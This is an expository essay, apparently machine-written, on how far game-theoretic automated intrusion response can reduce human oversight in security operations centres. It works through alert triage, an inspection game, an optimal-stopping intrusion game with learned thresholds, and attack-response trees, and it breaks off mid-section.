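# How far game-theoretic automated cyber defence can reduce the need for human oversight

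## How intrusions are handled, and what people decide

Game-theoretic cyber defence treats an intrusion into a computer network as a contest between an attacker and a defender. Researchers specify what each side can do, what it can see and how bad each outcome would be. From this they compute a strategy for the defender, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Software then carries out the actions that the strategy selects. These actions are known as intrusion response and consist of blocking traffic, revoking accounts, and isolating or restoring machines.

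People do most of the work of handling intrusions today. They belong to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems, sorts alerts and decides how to respond. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis from KTH in Stockholm, Hammar (2024) argues that human response cannot keep pace with the growing size and complexity of networks. Whether game theory can relieve the team depends on the task, because software that does one task may leave the others unchanged or even add to them.

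### From alert to recovery

In an ordinary intrusion, an attacker might buy an accounts clerk's stolen password, log in to the company's network at two in the morning, and start probing a file server from the clerk's workstation.

The login is an event, and so is a software update. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as any observable occurrence involving computing assets. It defines an incident much more narrowly, as an occurrence that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law or security rules. Most of the work in a security operations centre goes into finding the few incidents among the events.

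Detection software does the initial screening. Signature detection compares activity with stored descriptions of known attacks, so it identifies those attacks quickly but has trouble with new ones and needs constant updating. Anomaly detection models the normal behaviour of each user or machine and flags departures from it. It can catch a new kind of attack or a misused password, but it also flags harmless activity, such as a clerk finishing the accounts late. A patient attacker can also change their behaviour gradually so that the software comes to classify it as normal. In the invented case, a signature might match the probing tool, while the anomaly detector flags the unusual hour. A platform that collects logs from the whole network combines these findings and alerts an analyst.

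The analyst now has to decide whether the alert is real, a step known as triage. Triage is harder to automate than it looks, because when attacks are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious events and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.9 malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the alerts are real. At five minutes an alert, the team needs about 84 hours to read them all, a day's work for ten or eleven people.

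A better detection rate hardly helps, because even perfect detection would add only a tenth of a true alert per day. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reached much the same requirement for a small site with a few dozen workstations and a million log records and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that missed nothing needed a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% were genuine. Axelsson found no computer security experiments on how people respond to false alarms, but research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

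Real security operations centres receive large volumes of alerts. For *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 115 million network alerts from one centre over four years, or roughly 79,000 a day. In *99% False Positives*, a qualitative study of analysts' views, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) connect false alarms with burnout and argue for alarms that analysts can interpret.

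Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed twelve employees of a security operations centre real alarms from that centre. The employees sorted true alarms from false ones correctly in 83% of cases but seldom gave a correct justification. Twelve people at one centre is weak evidence, and the 83% means little without knowing what share of the alarms were true. If only 1% were, an analyst who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the time. The lack of correct justifications matters more for automation, because engineers cannot simply copy analysts' reasoning into software if the analysts cannot say why they were right.

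The software also can't just act on every alert. In the example above, a script that isolated a machine after each alert would be wrong 99 times in 100. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless, and it proposes a family of waiting-time policies. Waiting can help because evidence accumulates. If a second, fully independent detector with the same error rates flags the same event, the chance that the event is malicious rises from 1% to about 91%. Real detectors are rarely that independent, since the clerk working late may well set off both, and the attacker keeps working while the defender waits.

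Suppose the analyst calls the clerk and learns that the clerk was asleep at two. The team declares an incident and has to rank it against other open incidents. Nelson and colleagues advise against handling incidents in order of arrival. They suggest weighing how critical the affected system is, what the attack has done to data and operations, how far it has progressed, who the attacker seems to be and how recoverable the damage is. They regard this ranking as perhaps the most critical decision in the process. The team also decides whether to remove the attacker immediately or watch for a while to learn what else the attacker has reached. Watching yields evidence, but it may give the attacker time to compromise more systems.

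### What a response disrupts

Every response that hurts the attacker can also hurt the organisation. Hammar gives two examples of responses: shutting down compromised systems was key to stopping the WannaCry attack in 2017, and Sony divided its network into segments after it was attacked in 2014. The main actions differ a good deal in how much they harm the organisation.

| Action | What it does to the attacker | What it disrupts |
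|---|---|---|
| Block traffic | Cuts his connection | Legitimate users on the same address or route lose access |
| Revoke an account | Makes a stolen password useless | The owner cannot work; scheduled jobs under that account fail |
| Isolate a machine | Stops him moving on to others | Services on the machine stop, along with whatever depends on them |
| Redirect traffic to a decoy | Keeps him busy where the defender can watch | A customer redirected by mistake gets no real service |
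| Restore from a backup | Removes his tools and changes | Downtime, and loss of work done since the backup |
| Shut down a service | Ends all activity on it | Everyone who uses the service loses it |

In the invented case, an analyst would probably revoke the clerk's account and isolate the workstation on her own authority. She may need approval to isolate the file server, particularly if payroll runs from it in two days. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leadership may reserve the decision to shut down or rebuild a critical service, and they say the incident policy should name the roles that may disconnect or switch off equipment.

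Teams prepare much of this in advance as playbooks, which are response procedures that software can run when set conditions are met. For this intrusion, if an account logs in outside its usual hours and its machine probes more than fifty others within ten minutes, a playbook might revoke the account, isolate the machine and open a ticket, unless the machine is on the critical list. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider automatic containment for tasks like quarantining malware or moving an infected machine to a separate network, and recommend that staff can still choose containment actions manually.

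The playbook saves time at two in the morning because somebody chose the ten minutes, the fifty machines and the critical list in advance. Those choices become outdated, and Hammar objects that experts must configure rule-based systems, a slow and error-prone process that cannot keep up as the network changes. An attacker who learns the threshold can also stay below it by probing only forty-nine machines.

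Once the team has contained the intrusion, it removes anything the attacker left behind, fixes the vulnerability the attacker used and restores the affected systems. Staff check that the backups aren't compromised before using them, bring essential services back in the right order, and ask the system owners to confirm that things work. Recovery also interrupts operations, so staff have to decide when to do it. When the institute published the previous edition of its guidance in 2012, response and recovery usually took a day or two. According to Nelson and colleagues, recovery now often takes weeks or months.

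### Seven human tasks

The case contains seven jobs that are easy to lump together as "human oversight":

- modelling the network: recording which machines exist, what depends on them, and what an attacker could do from each;
- setting costs: deciding how bad a stolen payroll file is compared with a morning without the file server;
- judging alerts: working out whether the two o'clock login is an attack;
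- choosing the response: picking the account and the workstation over the server, and picking the moment;
- approving the response, which often falls to someone more senior than the person who chose it;
- supervising the system: noticing when a detector or an automated response has started to misbehave, and stopping or correcting it;
- answering for the result to customers, regulators and the board.

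A playbook automates some of the choices in handling an intrusion, but people must do more modelling and cost-setting beforehand. A game-theoretic system is meant to automate more, both judging the situation and choosing the response, even when nobody has written a procedure for it. It also requires more preparation, including stating the costs as numbers, which a playbook's author could leave implicit.

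### A small inspection game

A game with two players, each with two options, is the simplest illustration of what game theory contributes. Every night the defender decides whether to take the file server offline for an hour and inspect it. The attacker, who already has a foothold, decides whether to attack that night or lie low. In this game, an inspection always catches an attack in progress and finds nothing if the attacker is lying low.

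Each outcome has a payoff, a number that says how good it is for a player. For the defender it weighs damage from attacks against disruption from responses. Let an inspection cost 1 in disruption, an undetected attack cost 6, and catching the attacker be worth 4, or 3 after the cost of the inspection. The defender's payoffs are then:

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker lies low |
|---|---|---|
| Defender inspects | 3 | −1 |
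| Defender does not inspect | −6 | 0 |

Suppose for now that the game is zero-sum, meaning that the attacker's payoff is the negative of the defender's.

If the defender inspects every night, the attacker does not attack and the defender loses 1 a night. If the defender never inspects, the attacker attacks every night and the defender loses 6 a night. If the defender inspects every other night, an attacker who spots the pattern attacks only on the nights without an inspection, and the defender loses 3.5 a night on average. If the defender instead tosses a coin each evening to decide whether to inspect, the average number of inspections stays the same, but the attacker can no longer predict which nights will have one. The attacker's best reply is then to attack every night, and the defender's average loss falls to 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 a night.

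A coin is not the best randomiser, though. Let p be the probability of an inspection. The defender's average payoff is 3p − 6(1 − p) if the attacker attacks and −p if he lies low. The attacker will choose whichever is worse for the defender, so the defender does best where the two are equal:

3p − 6(1 − p) = −p, which gives p = 0.6.

A defender who inspects at random on 60% of nights loses 0.6 a night on average, whatever the attacker does. Choosing among actions at random with set probabilities is called a mixed strategy. By the same calculation, the attacker attacks on 10% of nights. If he attacked more often, the defender would gain by inspecting every night, and if he attacked less often, by never inspecting. At 60% and 10%, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

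In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy limits the defender's average loss whatever strategy the attacker chooses. Even an attacker who knows the 60% cannot push the average loss above 0.6, provided he does not learn the result of tonight's draw. Researchers measure how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium by its exploitability, which is the total the players could gain if each switched to a best response to the other's current strategy. It is zero at equilibrium. The coin-tossing defender also loses 0.6 on average against an attacker who attacks on 10% of nights. But that attacker could raise the loss to 1.5 by attacking every night, while the defender would gain nothing by switching, so the pair's exploitability is 0.9.

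These results depend on the numbers in the table, which people supplied. If the damage from an undetected attack is 12 instead of 6, the right inspection rate rises from 60% to 75%. The defender cannot use the algebra to determine which damage figure is correct.

The result also depends on the zero-sum assumption, which implies that the attacker gains when the defender inspects needlessly. That might be true of a saboteur but is hardly true of a thief. Suppose a thief gains 6 from an undetected attack, loses 9 if caught, and gets nothing for lying low. Attacking breaks even for him when the defender inspects on 40% of nights. If both sides choose without seeing the other's strategy, the defender inspects at that rate in the Nash equilibrium, while the thief still attacks on 10% of nights and the defender loses 0.6 on average.

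The defender can do better by moving first. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. If the defender credibly commits to inspecting on 41% of nights, the thief no longer gains by attacking, so he stops, and the defender's loss falls to 0.41. But the commitment deters him only if the defender has estimated his payoffs correctly. If his penalty for being caught is 4 rather than 9, he still gains by attacking at a 41% inspection rate, so he attacks every night and the defender loses about 2.3.

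Unlike a fixed rule, a game includes an opponent who adapts. Hammar (2024) makes the same distinction in a set of lecture slides, *Automated Intrusion Response*. Against a static attacker, the defender only has to solve an optimisation problem, but a dynamic attacker chooses when to start and stop in view of the defender's strategy. Real intrusions are far larger than the inspection game. They unfold over many steps, involve chance, and are visible to the defender only through alerts. Intrusions are therefore usually modelled as partially observed stochastic games, where "partially observed" means that at least one player cannot see the true state. The ideas from the inspection game still apply, but these games are too complex to solve by hand.

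### In, on and out of the loop

Once software has a strategy, an organisation must also decide what part people play while the software runs. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before the software carries it out. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the software runs without human involvement. Practitioners often use finer gradations, and one system can combine these arrangements, for example by blocking a network address automatically but requiring a person's approval before acting on the payroll server.

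The usual argument for giving people a less direct role is speed, and attacks run by AI systems strengthen it. Lohn, Knack and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Cyber Defence*, a joint report from research centres at Georgetown University and the Alan Turing Institute, cite HermeticWiper, malware that Russia launched against Ukrainian computers on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it and published signatures within hours, yet it was still disabling machines at least a month into the war. They argue that an automated defender loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step. They also note that human defenders seldom have full freedom to act without approval either, and that not every attack is fast: large file transfers take time, and even an automated attacker may go slowly to avoid detection. People may therefore still have time to make some decisions themselves.

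Lohn and colleagues require, among other things, that operators can redirect or terminate the system and that it gives them enough information to follow what is happening. Without both, a human on the loop cannot really supervise it. Taking people out of the loop removes them from approval and live supervision, but somebody still has to model the network, set the costs and answer for the outcome.

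Requiring approval can also undo the strategy it is meant to check. In the earlier zero-sum inspection game, the software might request a server inspection on a random 60% of nights, with a manager approving each request. If she dislikes the downtime and refuses one request in three, inspections fall to 40% of nights. The attacker notices and attacks every night, which raises the average loss from 0.6 to 2.4. Each refusal looked reasonable on its own, because on most nights an inspection would have found nothing. The calculation changes if the manager refuses because she knows something the model leaves out, such as that payroll is running late and an hour offline tonight would cause a loss far greater than 1.

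## Deciding when to respond to a suspected intrusion

The trigger in a playbook is hard to set because the software locks out people who are doing their jobs if it is too sensitive and gives an attacker more time if it is too lax. Defenders can use game theory to compute the trigger from measured alerts and stated losses, taking into account that the attacker will adjust to it.

An optimal stopping problem is one in which the only decision is when to act. Hammar and Stadler (2023), in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers*, model intrusion response as a game in which both sides face such a problem. The defender decides when to respond, and the attacker decides when to break in and when to leave. They note that most earlier work on learning defender strategies used attackers who never adapt. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025)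 also leaves adaptive attackers to future work, calling them "a formidable research challenge". It gives the example of an intruder who holds back when he expects the closest monitoring. The stopping game can represent this behaviour because its attacker chooses when to act.

### Three states and seven actions

The game has three states: no intrusion, intrusion under way, and game over. At each step, the attacker and defender simultaneously choose either "continue", which means doing nothing, or "stop", which means making a move. The attacker has two stops, one to start the intrusion and one to abandon it. The defender has seven, and each triggers the next action on a fixed list ordered from least to most disruptive.

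| Stops left | Defensive action | Payoff if there is no intrusion | Payoff during an intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Revoke user certificates and recover suspect accounts | −0.29 | 2.86 |
| 6 | Block internet addresses that the detector has flagged | −0.33 | 3.33 |
| 5 | Drop traffic that sets off priority 1 alerts | −0.40 | 4.00 |
| 4 | Drop traffic that sets off priority 2 alerts | −0.50 | 5.00 |
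| 3 | Drop traffic that sets off priority 3 alerts | −0.67 | 6.67 |
| 2 | Drop traffic that sets off priority 4 alerts | −1.00 | 10.00 |
| 1 | Block all incoming traffic at the gateway | −2.00 | 20.00 |

The game is zero-sum. With l stops left, the defender gains 20/l for acting during an intrusion and loses 2/l for acting when there is none. The defender also loses 1 for each step in which an intrusion continues and they do nothing. The payoff is zero if the defender waits when there is no intrusion, or if the attacker quits in that step.

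Each step in the experiment lasts 30 seconds. At these values, needlessly cutting off every client carries the same penalty as one minute of intrusion. A hospital or a bank would probably want different values.

In his thesis, Hammar labels priority 1 "very low" and priority 4 "high", which reverses the numbering in Snort, the widely used detector that supplies the alerts. Taken literally, his order of actions means the defender first drops the traffic that triggered the least serious alerts.

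Only the gateway block is certain to end the game. Until the defender uses it, an ongoing intrusion ends in each step with probability 1/(2l), where l is the number of defensive actions left. This probability is 1 in 14 before the defender has acted and 1 in 2 once only the gateway block remains. Hammar explains that a defence may not take full effect until the attacker reaches a certain stage.

The defender sees alerts. The attacker also sees the defender's past actions and the true state, so he can calculate exactly how suspicious the defender is, but he can't see the defender's choice in the current step. Few real intruders know this much. But a strategy that limits the damage from such an opponent also covers an attacker with inside knowledge of the monitoring, as Hammar and Stadler noted when they first set out the game in *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping*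 (2022).

### From alert counts to a belief

The defender cannot see the state, so it works with a belief, the probability that an intrusion is under way given everything it has observed. In each 30-second step it observes one number, the sum of that step's alerts weighted by priority. Hammar and Stadler collected hundreds of measurements, and this one differed most between quiet periods and intrusions.

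Suppose the belief stands at 0.10 and the next alert count is high. Suppose also that a high count has probability 0.6 during an intrusion and 0.1 otherwise. Bayes' rule then gives

(0.10 × 0.6) / (0.10 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 0.40.

A second high count raises the belief to 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. If the second count had been normal, the belief would have dropped to about 0.23. Each high count multiplies the odds of an intrusion by six, so several moderately informative readings in a row can justify an action that one reading could not.

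This arithmetic leaves out intrusions that start or end between one step and the next. The full update includes them:

new belief in state s′ ∝ P(alerts | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, both actions) × P(attacker's action | s, old belief) × old belief in s

The sum runs over the possible previous states s and the attacker's possible actions, and the results are scaled to add up to 1. The third factor is the attacker's strategy, so the defender cannot interpret its alerts without assuming something about how the attacker behaves.

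The assumption affects the result considerably, as the earlier example with a belief of 0.40 and a second high count shows, if we ignore the chance that the defences themselves end the intrusion. If the defender assumes that an attacker still outside would break in at this step with probability 0.2, the probability of an intrusion rises to 0.52 before the new alerts come in and to 0.87 after the high count. If the defender instead expects nobody new to break in, and expects an attacker already inside to quit half the time, the same high count gives 0.67. That last figure also depends on the model's simplification that the defender learns when the attacker quits, whereas a real defender gets no notice when an intruder logs off.

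The attacker's strategy in the stopping game also determines the base rate, which is how often intrusions begin. An organisation could estimate this rate from its own records in the earlier triage example, but here it comes from solving a game in which an attacker is always waiting at the gateway for a good moment to begin. A defender built on this assumption might act far too readily for an organisation that suffers one serious intrusion a year.

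### Why blocking the gateway needs the strongest belief

Hammar and Stadler prove that the defender can reply optimally to any fixed attacker strategy with a very simple rule. With l stops left, act if the belief is at least α_l, and otherwise wait. The thresholds are ordered:

α_1 ≥ α_2 ≥ … ≥ α_7.

Because l counts the stops that remain, α_7 is the threshold for the first action, revoking certificates, and α_1 is the threshold for the last, blocking the gateway. Suppose, for illustration, that the thresholds rise from 0.30 for certificates to 0.85 for the gateway. In the example, the first high alert count raises the belief to 0.40, so the defender revokes certificates. The second raises it to 0.80, which may trigger the next action but would not trigger the gateway block, even if that were the only action left.

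The proof requires that a larger number of alerts is never weaker evidence of an intrusion than a smaller number. More precisely, the probability of a given alert count during an intrusion, divided by its probability when there is none, must never fall as the count rises. Statisticians call this property total positivity of order 2. It would fail, for example, if a harmless nightly backup regularly set off more alerts than any attack, or if intruders switched off logging, so that an absence of alerts suggested an intrusion.

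To check the condition, Hammar and Stadler made about 72 million comparisons of pairs of alert counts in their estimated distributions and found that "almost all" satisfied it. Hammar later refitted the distributions and got the same result from about 241 million comparisons. The theorem requires every comparison to satisfy the condition, so for this network the threshold rule is well supported as an approximation but not strictly proven to be optimal.

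It seems obvious that the costliest action should need the strongest belief, since a mistake costs more. That explains less than one might expect here, because the reward for being right grows at the same rate as the penalty for being wrong. Let b be the belief, and consider a defender who looks only at the current step and expects the attacker to stay. Acting beats waiting when

20b/l − 2(1 − b)/l > −b, which simplifies to b > 2/(22 + l).

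That is about 7% for revoking certificates and 9% for blocking the gateway, so the two barely differ. A wider gap has to come from what the defender gives up by acting now. Revoking certificates leaves six actions available, while blocking the gateway leaves none. A defender who blocks at a belief of 0.40 can no longer wait another 30 seconds, see the next alert count, and then either block at 0.80 or not block at all.

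The attacker's best replies have thresholds too. He breaks in only while the defender seems unlikely to act, and once inside he leaves when a response becomes likely. He has one threshold for entering and one for leaving at each number of remaining stops, fourteen in all.

These are best replies to a fixed opponent, and a fixed threshold is easy to exploit. If the defender always acted when its belief in an intrusion reached 0.50, an attacker who could calculate that belief would know when to leave. The defender can counter this by randomising, as in the inspection game. Hammar and Stadler prove that the stopping game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and the strategies they computed were clearly random.

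### Learning the thresholds by self-play

Exact equilibria of partially observed games are generally too hard to compute, so researchers approximate them. In one old method, fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the opponent's record so far. In the inspection game, suppose the defender starts by not inspecting and the attacker by attacking. The defender then inspects every night, and after three attacks the attacker's best reply is to stop attacking. The defender keeps inspecting until night 30, when attacks have fallen to 10% of the record and its own inspection rate has reached 97%. It then stops inspecting, and the rate falls to about 60% by night 48, when attacking becomes the best reply again. The inspection rate next peaks at 81%, and the swings keep shrinking around the equilibrium rates of 60% for inspections and 10% for attacks.

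Hammar and Stadler adapt this to the stopping game in an algorithm they call Threshold Fictitious Self-Play. It uses the theorem to reduce each best reply to a short list of numbers:

1. Both players start with random thresholds.
2. With the attacker's strategy held fixed, the algorithm improves the defender's seven thresholds. It shifts each one slightly up or down at random and simulates a game, then simulates another with all the shifts reversed. It uses the difference between the two scores to adjust the thresholds, and repeats this 50 times.
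3. It does the same for the attacker's fourteen thresholds, with the defender's strategy held fixed.
4. It adds the results to a store for each player. A player's new strategy is to draw a set of thresholds at random from its own store, which makes the strategy mixed.
5. It estimates the exploitability of the two strategies and returns to step 2 unless the estimate has fallen below 0.2.

During the search, the thresholds are slightly soft, so that small shifts in them produce small changes in the score. With a threshold of 0.50, the defender acts with a 98% probability at a belief of 0.55 and a 2% probability at a belief of 0.45.

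Working with so few numbers saves a lot of computation. In simulation, the algorithm converged much faster than Neural Fictitious Self-Play, a general method that trains neural networks and doesn't use thresholds. But Heuristic Search Value Iteration, a dynamic-programming method, reached a low error within an hour, and Hammar and Stadler concluded that it converges about as well as the threshold-based algorithm.

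Another limitation, which Hammar notes, is that the procedure for adjusting thresholds converges to a local optimum, meaning a set of thresholds that no small change improves, although a quite different set might do better. The stopping test has the same weakness because it estimates exploitability from approximate best replies. If the search misses a clever attack, the estimate will be too low.

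### The test on 31 emulated devices

Hammar and Stadler built a virtual copy of a company network with 31 devices, including web servers, databases and a gateway running Snort. Artificial clients used the services while a scripted attacker ran real attack tools against them. The researchers measured alert counts over 23,000 steps of 30 seconds, about eight days of network activity, and estimated one distribution of alerts for quiet periods and another for intrusions. The algorithm then learned its strategies in a fast simulator that drew alerts from those distributions.

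The training was repeated four times with different random seeds. Each run took about five hours in the simulator, plus around twelve hours to test the strategies on the emulated network. Each round of self-play included an evaluation of the current strategies in 500 simulated games and five emulated ones.

Two simple fixed rules served as baselines. One took a defensive action whenever any alert appeared. The other, based on Snort's recommendations, acted once Snort had dropped 100 packets.

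| Defender | Average intrusion length | Client traffic blocked | Attacker traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | 2 steps (60 seconds) | Slightly more than Snort | Most |
| Snort rule | 3 steps (90 seconds) | Least | Less than the learned strategy |
| Act on any alert | Close to 0 | Most | Least |

The rule in the bottom row scored well because it tended to use up all seven actions before any intrusion began, which shut out the clients and left the attacker with nothing to attack. Compared with Snort, the learned strategy shortened the average intrusion by a step but blocked somewhat more client traffic. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the blocked clients were doing, and Hammar and Stadler say only that the extra blocking was slight.

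As the attacker improved its timing over the rounds of self-play, both fixed rules scored worse, while the learned strategy improved. This ability to adapt is the main potential benefit of modelling the attacker as an opponent.

Still, the comparison used only one setting of the Snort rule, and an engineer might have closed part of the gap by tuning the 100-packet trigger. The test included no human analyst, so it cannot show whether the software times responses better than a security operations centre would. Hammar and Stadler also could not compare their strategies directly with most earlier ones, which other researchers had designed for custom simulations. When Hammar restated the study in his thesis, he reported exploitability, reward and blocked traffic but left out the intrusion lengths.

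In a separate calculation of the equilibrium, the defender's expected payoff is lowest when it puts the probability of an intrusion at around 0.25. Hammar and Stadler interpret this to mean that the attacker wants the defender to be uncertain, but not so suspicious that it uses up its actions before the attacker gets in. They also found that the defender's expected payoff is nearly the same with one action left as with seven, which might suggest that the six milder actions add little. But the calculation had an approximation error of 4, which could easily hide a useful difference.

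### An attacker who chooses only his timing

The attacker in this game chooses only when to start and when to stop. Once inside, he runs commands drawn at random from a list of 25 scans, password-guessing attacks and exploits of known flaws. He can calculate exactly how strongly the defender believes an intrusion is under way, but he can keep that belief down only by leaving. He cannot switch to quieter tools, spread a scan over a week, or forge alerts to provoke a shutdown.

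The stopping game fixes the distribution of alerts during an intrusion, which rules out an attacker who adapts to avoid detection. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025) studies such an attacker against a standard detector that adds up evidence until the total crosses a threshold. The attacker knows how strictly the defender limits false alarms, and he makes his activity look more and more like normal traffic as the limit tightens. A companion paper, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), points out that the classical results for discrete-time detectors no longer hold against him. If an attacker in the stopping game halved his noise, the defender would still be using thresholds and belief updates based on the noisier attack.

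The alert distributions also stay fixed whatever the defender has already done, because they depend only on whether an intrusion is under way. On a real network, blocking the flagged addresses would presumably change the alerts that follow. A drop in alerts might mean that the block had worked or that the attacker had found another way in, but in the belief update it counts as evidence that there is no intrusion.

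Hammar and Stadler did not run the strategies on the real network, for safety reasons. They argue that the strategies performed almost as well on the emulated network as in the simulator, and that this gives them confidence about the real one. The agreement shows that the simulator captured the emulated network well. It is weaker evidence about a live company, because the emulated network had the same artificial clients, who arrived at the same average rate around the clock and chose their activities at random, so there were no quiet nights or month-end payroll runs.

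Researchers in this field still commonly test on copies of networks. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026), which uses language models to plan recovery, also checks its commands in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a network that runs the same software. This caution is sensible because one of the seven actions takes the whole organisation offline. But the result of two steps against three comes from an emulated network, so the experiment does not show how often the software would block a working company's gateway by mistake.

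### What people no longer have to write

The stopping game removes the need to write trigger rules. Nobody has to decide that fifty probes in ten minutes is too many, or guess how an attacker will respond to that limit. The algorithm computes when to take each action and can recompute this if the costs change.

In exchange, people have to stage attacks and measure the alerts. The estimated distributions are specific to one network with one set of clients, so people may have to repeat the measurements after adding a server or updating the detector. For future work, Hammar and Stadler list strategies that transfer to other networks or adapt as a network changes. People also still build the network model, set the costs, and choose and order the seven actions.

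The software takes over only part of the work of judging alerts. The belief is a single number for the whole network, so a value of 0.80 means that somebody is probably inside, but not who or where. The action that revokes certificates applies to accounts that the attacker is expected to have compromised, but the game cannot identify them. In the case of the stolen password, a detector or an analyst would still have to connect the intrusion with the accounts clerk.

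The resulting strategy is fairly easy to supervise by the standards of machine learning. An engineer can plot the probability of each action against the belief and quickly see whether the software blocks the gateway too readily. Individual decisions are harder to check because the strategy is random near its thresholds. With the same belief and the same number of actions left, the software may act one day and wait the next, and neither choice would be a fault.

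An organisation could also keep a person in charge of the response. Hammar and Stadler suggest that a stop could alert a human operator at the computed moment instead of triggering the response. If the beliefs were accurate, an alert sent at a belief of 0.40 would concern a real intrusion 40% of the time, compared with 1% for the raw alerts in the triage example.

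## Choosing among many possible responses

In the stopping game, people had already put the seven actions in order, so the software only had to decide when to take each one. But an analyst who finds a stolen password in use can act on the account, the workstation or the file server, and each response leaves the attacker with different options. To choose among them, software needs a model of how the machines depend on one another, and a model of even a small network has too many states to examine one by one.

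### Attack-response trees

*Game-Theoretic Intrusion Response and Recovery* (Zonouz, 2011), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Illinois, describes the Response and Recovery Engine, which uses attack-response trees to help choose responses. The root of a tree is an outcome the organisation wants to prevent. AND and OR gates break that outcome into smaller failures, and the leaves are failures a detector can report. Experts attach responses to some nodes, and a successful response clears every failure beneath its node.

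The trees describe consequences rather than methods of attack, so an expert has to know that a web service fails if either the web server or the name server fails, but doesn't have to list every way of breaking into either server.

One of Zonouz's examples is the control network of a small power grid. The grid has three generators, any one of which can carry the load. An operator console and a power-flow server both compute control commands. A simplified version of his tree has five leaves, where each name means that an attacker has compromised that component:

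control lost = (console AND power-flow server) OR (generator 1 AND generator 2 AND generator 3)

Like the defender in the stopping game, the engine uses Bayes' rule to turn alerts into probabilities, but it calculates one for each leaf instead of one for the whole network. Suppose alerts put the console at 0.80 and generator 1 at 0.90, while the three components without alerts stay at 0.05. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its inputs, which gives 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the two control servers and 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 for the generators. An OR gate gives the probability that at least one of its inputs has happened. Here that is 1 − 0.96 × 0.998, or about 4.2%.

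The engine can switch to a spare console, restart generator 1's controller, or do nothing. The table shows the probability of losing control immediately after each choice, and again after the attacker has compromised the component whose compromise does the most damage.

| Response | Control lost now | After the attacker's worst next move |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4.2% | 80% |
| Restart generator 1's controller | 4.0% | 80% |
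| Switch to the spare console | 0.2% | 5.2% |

Unless the engine switches consoles, the attacker needs only the power-flow server to complete the attack. A generator matters less because two others can still carry the load. The Zonouz engine chose the same response in the full twelve-component version of this example.

Looking ahead matters most when the better response is expensive. If switching consoles cost twenty times as much as restarting the controller, a rule based on the immediate drop in risk per unit of cost would rank the restart slightly higher. Restarting would then leave the attacker one move away from an 80% chance of success.

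The gate arithmetic assumes the leaves are independent, but in real intrusions they often aren't. If one stolen administrator password opened both the console and the power-flow server, the chance that the attacker held both would be close to 80%, not 4%. An expert could add a leaf for the shared password, but only if somebody had noticed that the machines shared it.

### Planning against the worst next move

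The engine treats the contest as a Stackelberg game played over many rounds. It responds first, and the attacker sees the response before making his own move. The engine doesn't know what the attacker wants, so it assumes that he will do whatever hurts the defender most. Leaving out the chance that a move fails, it computes the value of a state s as

V(s) = max over responses [ r₁ + √γ × min over attacks ( r₂ + √γ × V(s″) ) ].

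Here r₁ and r₂ are the defender's payoffs from the two moves, and s″ is the state after both. The discount factor γ, which was 0.99 in the experiments, makes later rounds count slightly less. The payoff for a response rises the more it reduces the probability at the root of the tree and falls with its cost.

This attacker sees each response before he replies, so the engine would gain nothing by randomising to hide its choice and can pick the best action. The defender in the inspection game had to randomise because the attacker chose without seeing that night's decision.

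Zonouz divided the work between two levels. An engine on each machine keeps up to three trees for each asset, covering confidentiality, integrity and availability, and chooses local responses. It sends only the probabilities at the roots of its trees to a central engine, which uses them as the leaves of a tree for the whole network. The central engine can coordinate responses that no single machine could carry out. It also provides some protection if an attacker takes over a machine and its local engine, although the compromised engine could presumably send false probabilities.

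To test the engine, Zonouz compared it with a lookup table that mapped each alert to the lowest-cost response that would clear it. The test used a six-leaf tree, which has 64 possible starting states, and an attacker who always made the most damaging move. When the two sides took turns, recovery with the engine never cost more than recovery with the table. When the attacker made two moves for every response, the engine did worse than the table in 5 of the 64 cases, because its responses were calculated for alternating moves. Zonouz reported how often each method had the lower cost, but not the size of the difference.

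The power-grid example also assumes that an operator has to help carry out each response, even though the engine chooses it. The engine can therefore choose only one response at a time.

### When both sides have something to gain

An expert can also put both sides' options into one tree. In *Automating Cyber Defence Responses using Attack-Defence Trees and Game Theory*, Jhawar, Mauw and Zakiuddin use attack-defence trees, in which each attack can have a countermeasure and each countermeasure a counterattack. They list each side's complete plans from the tree, then use a program to find Nash equilibria from the plans and their payoffs.

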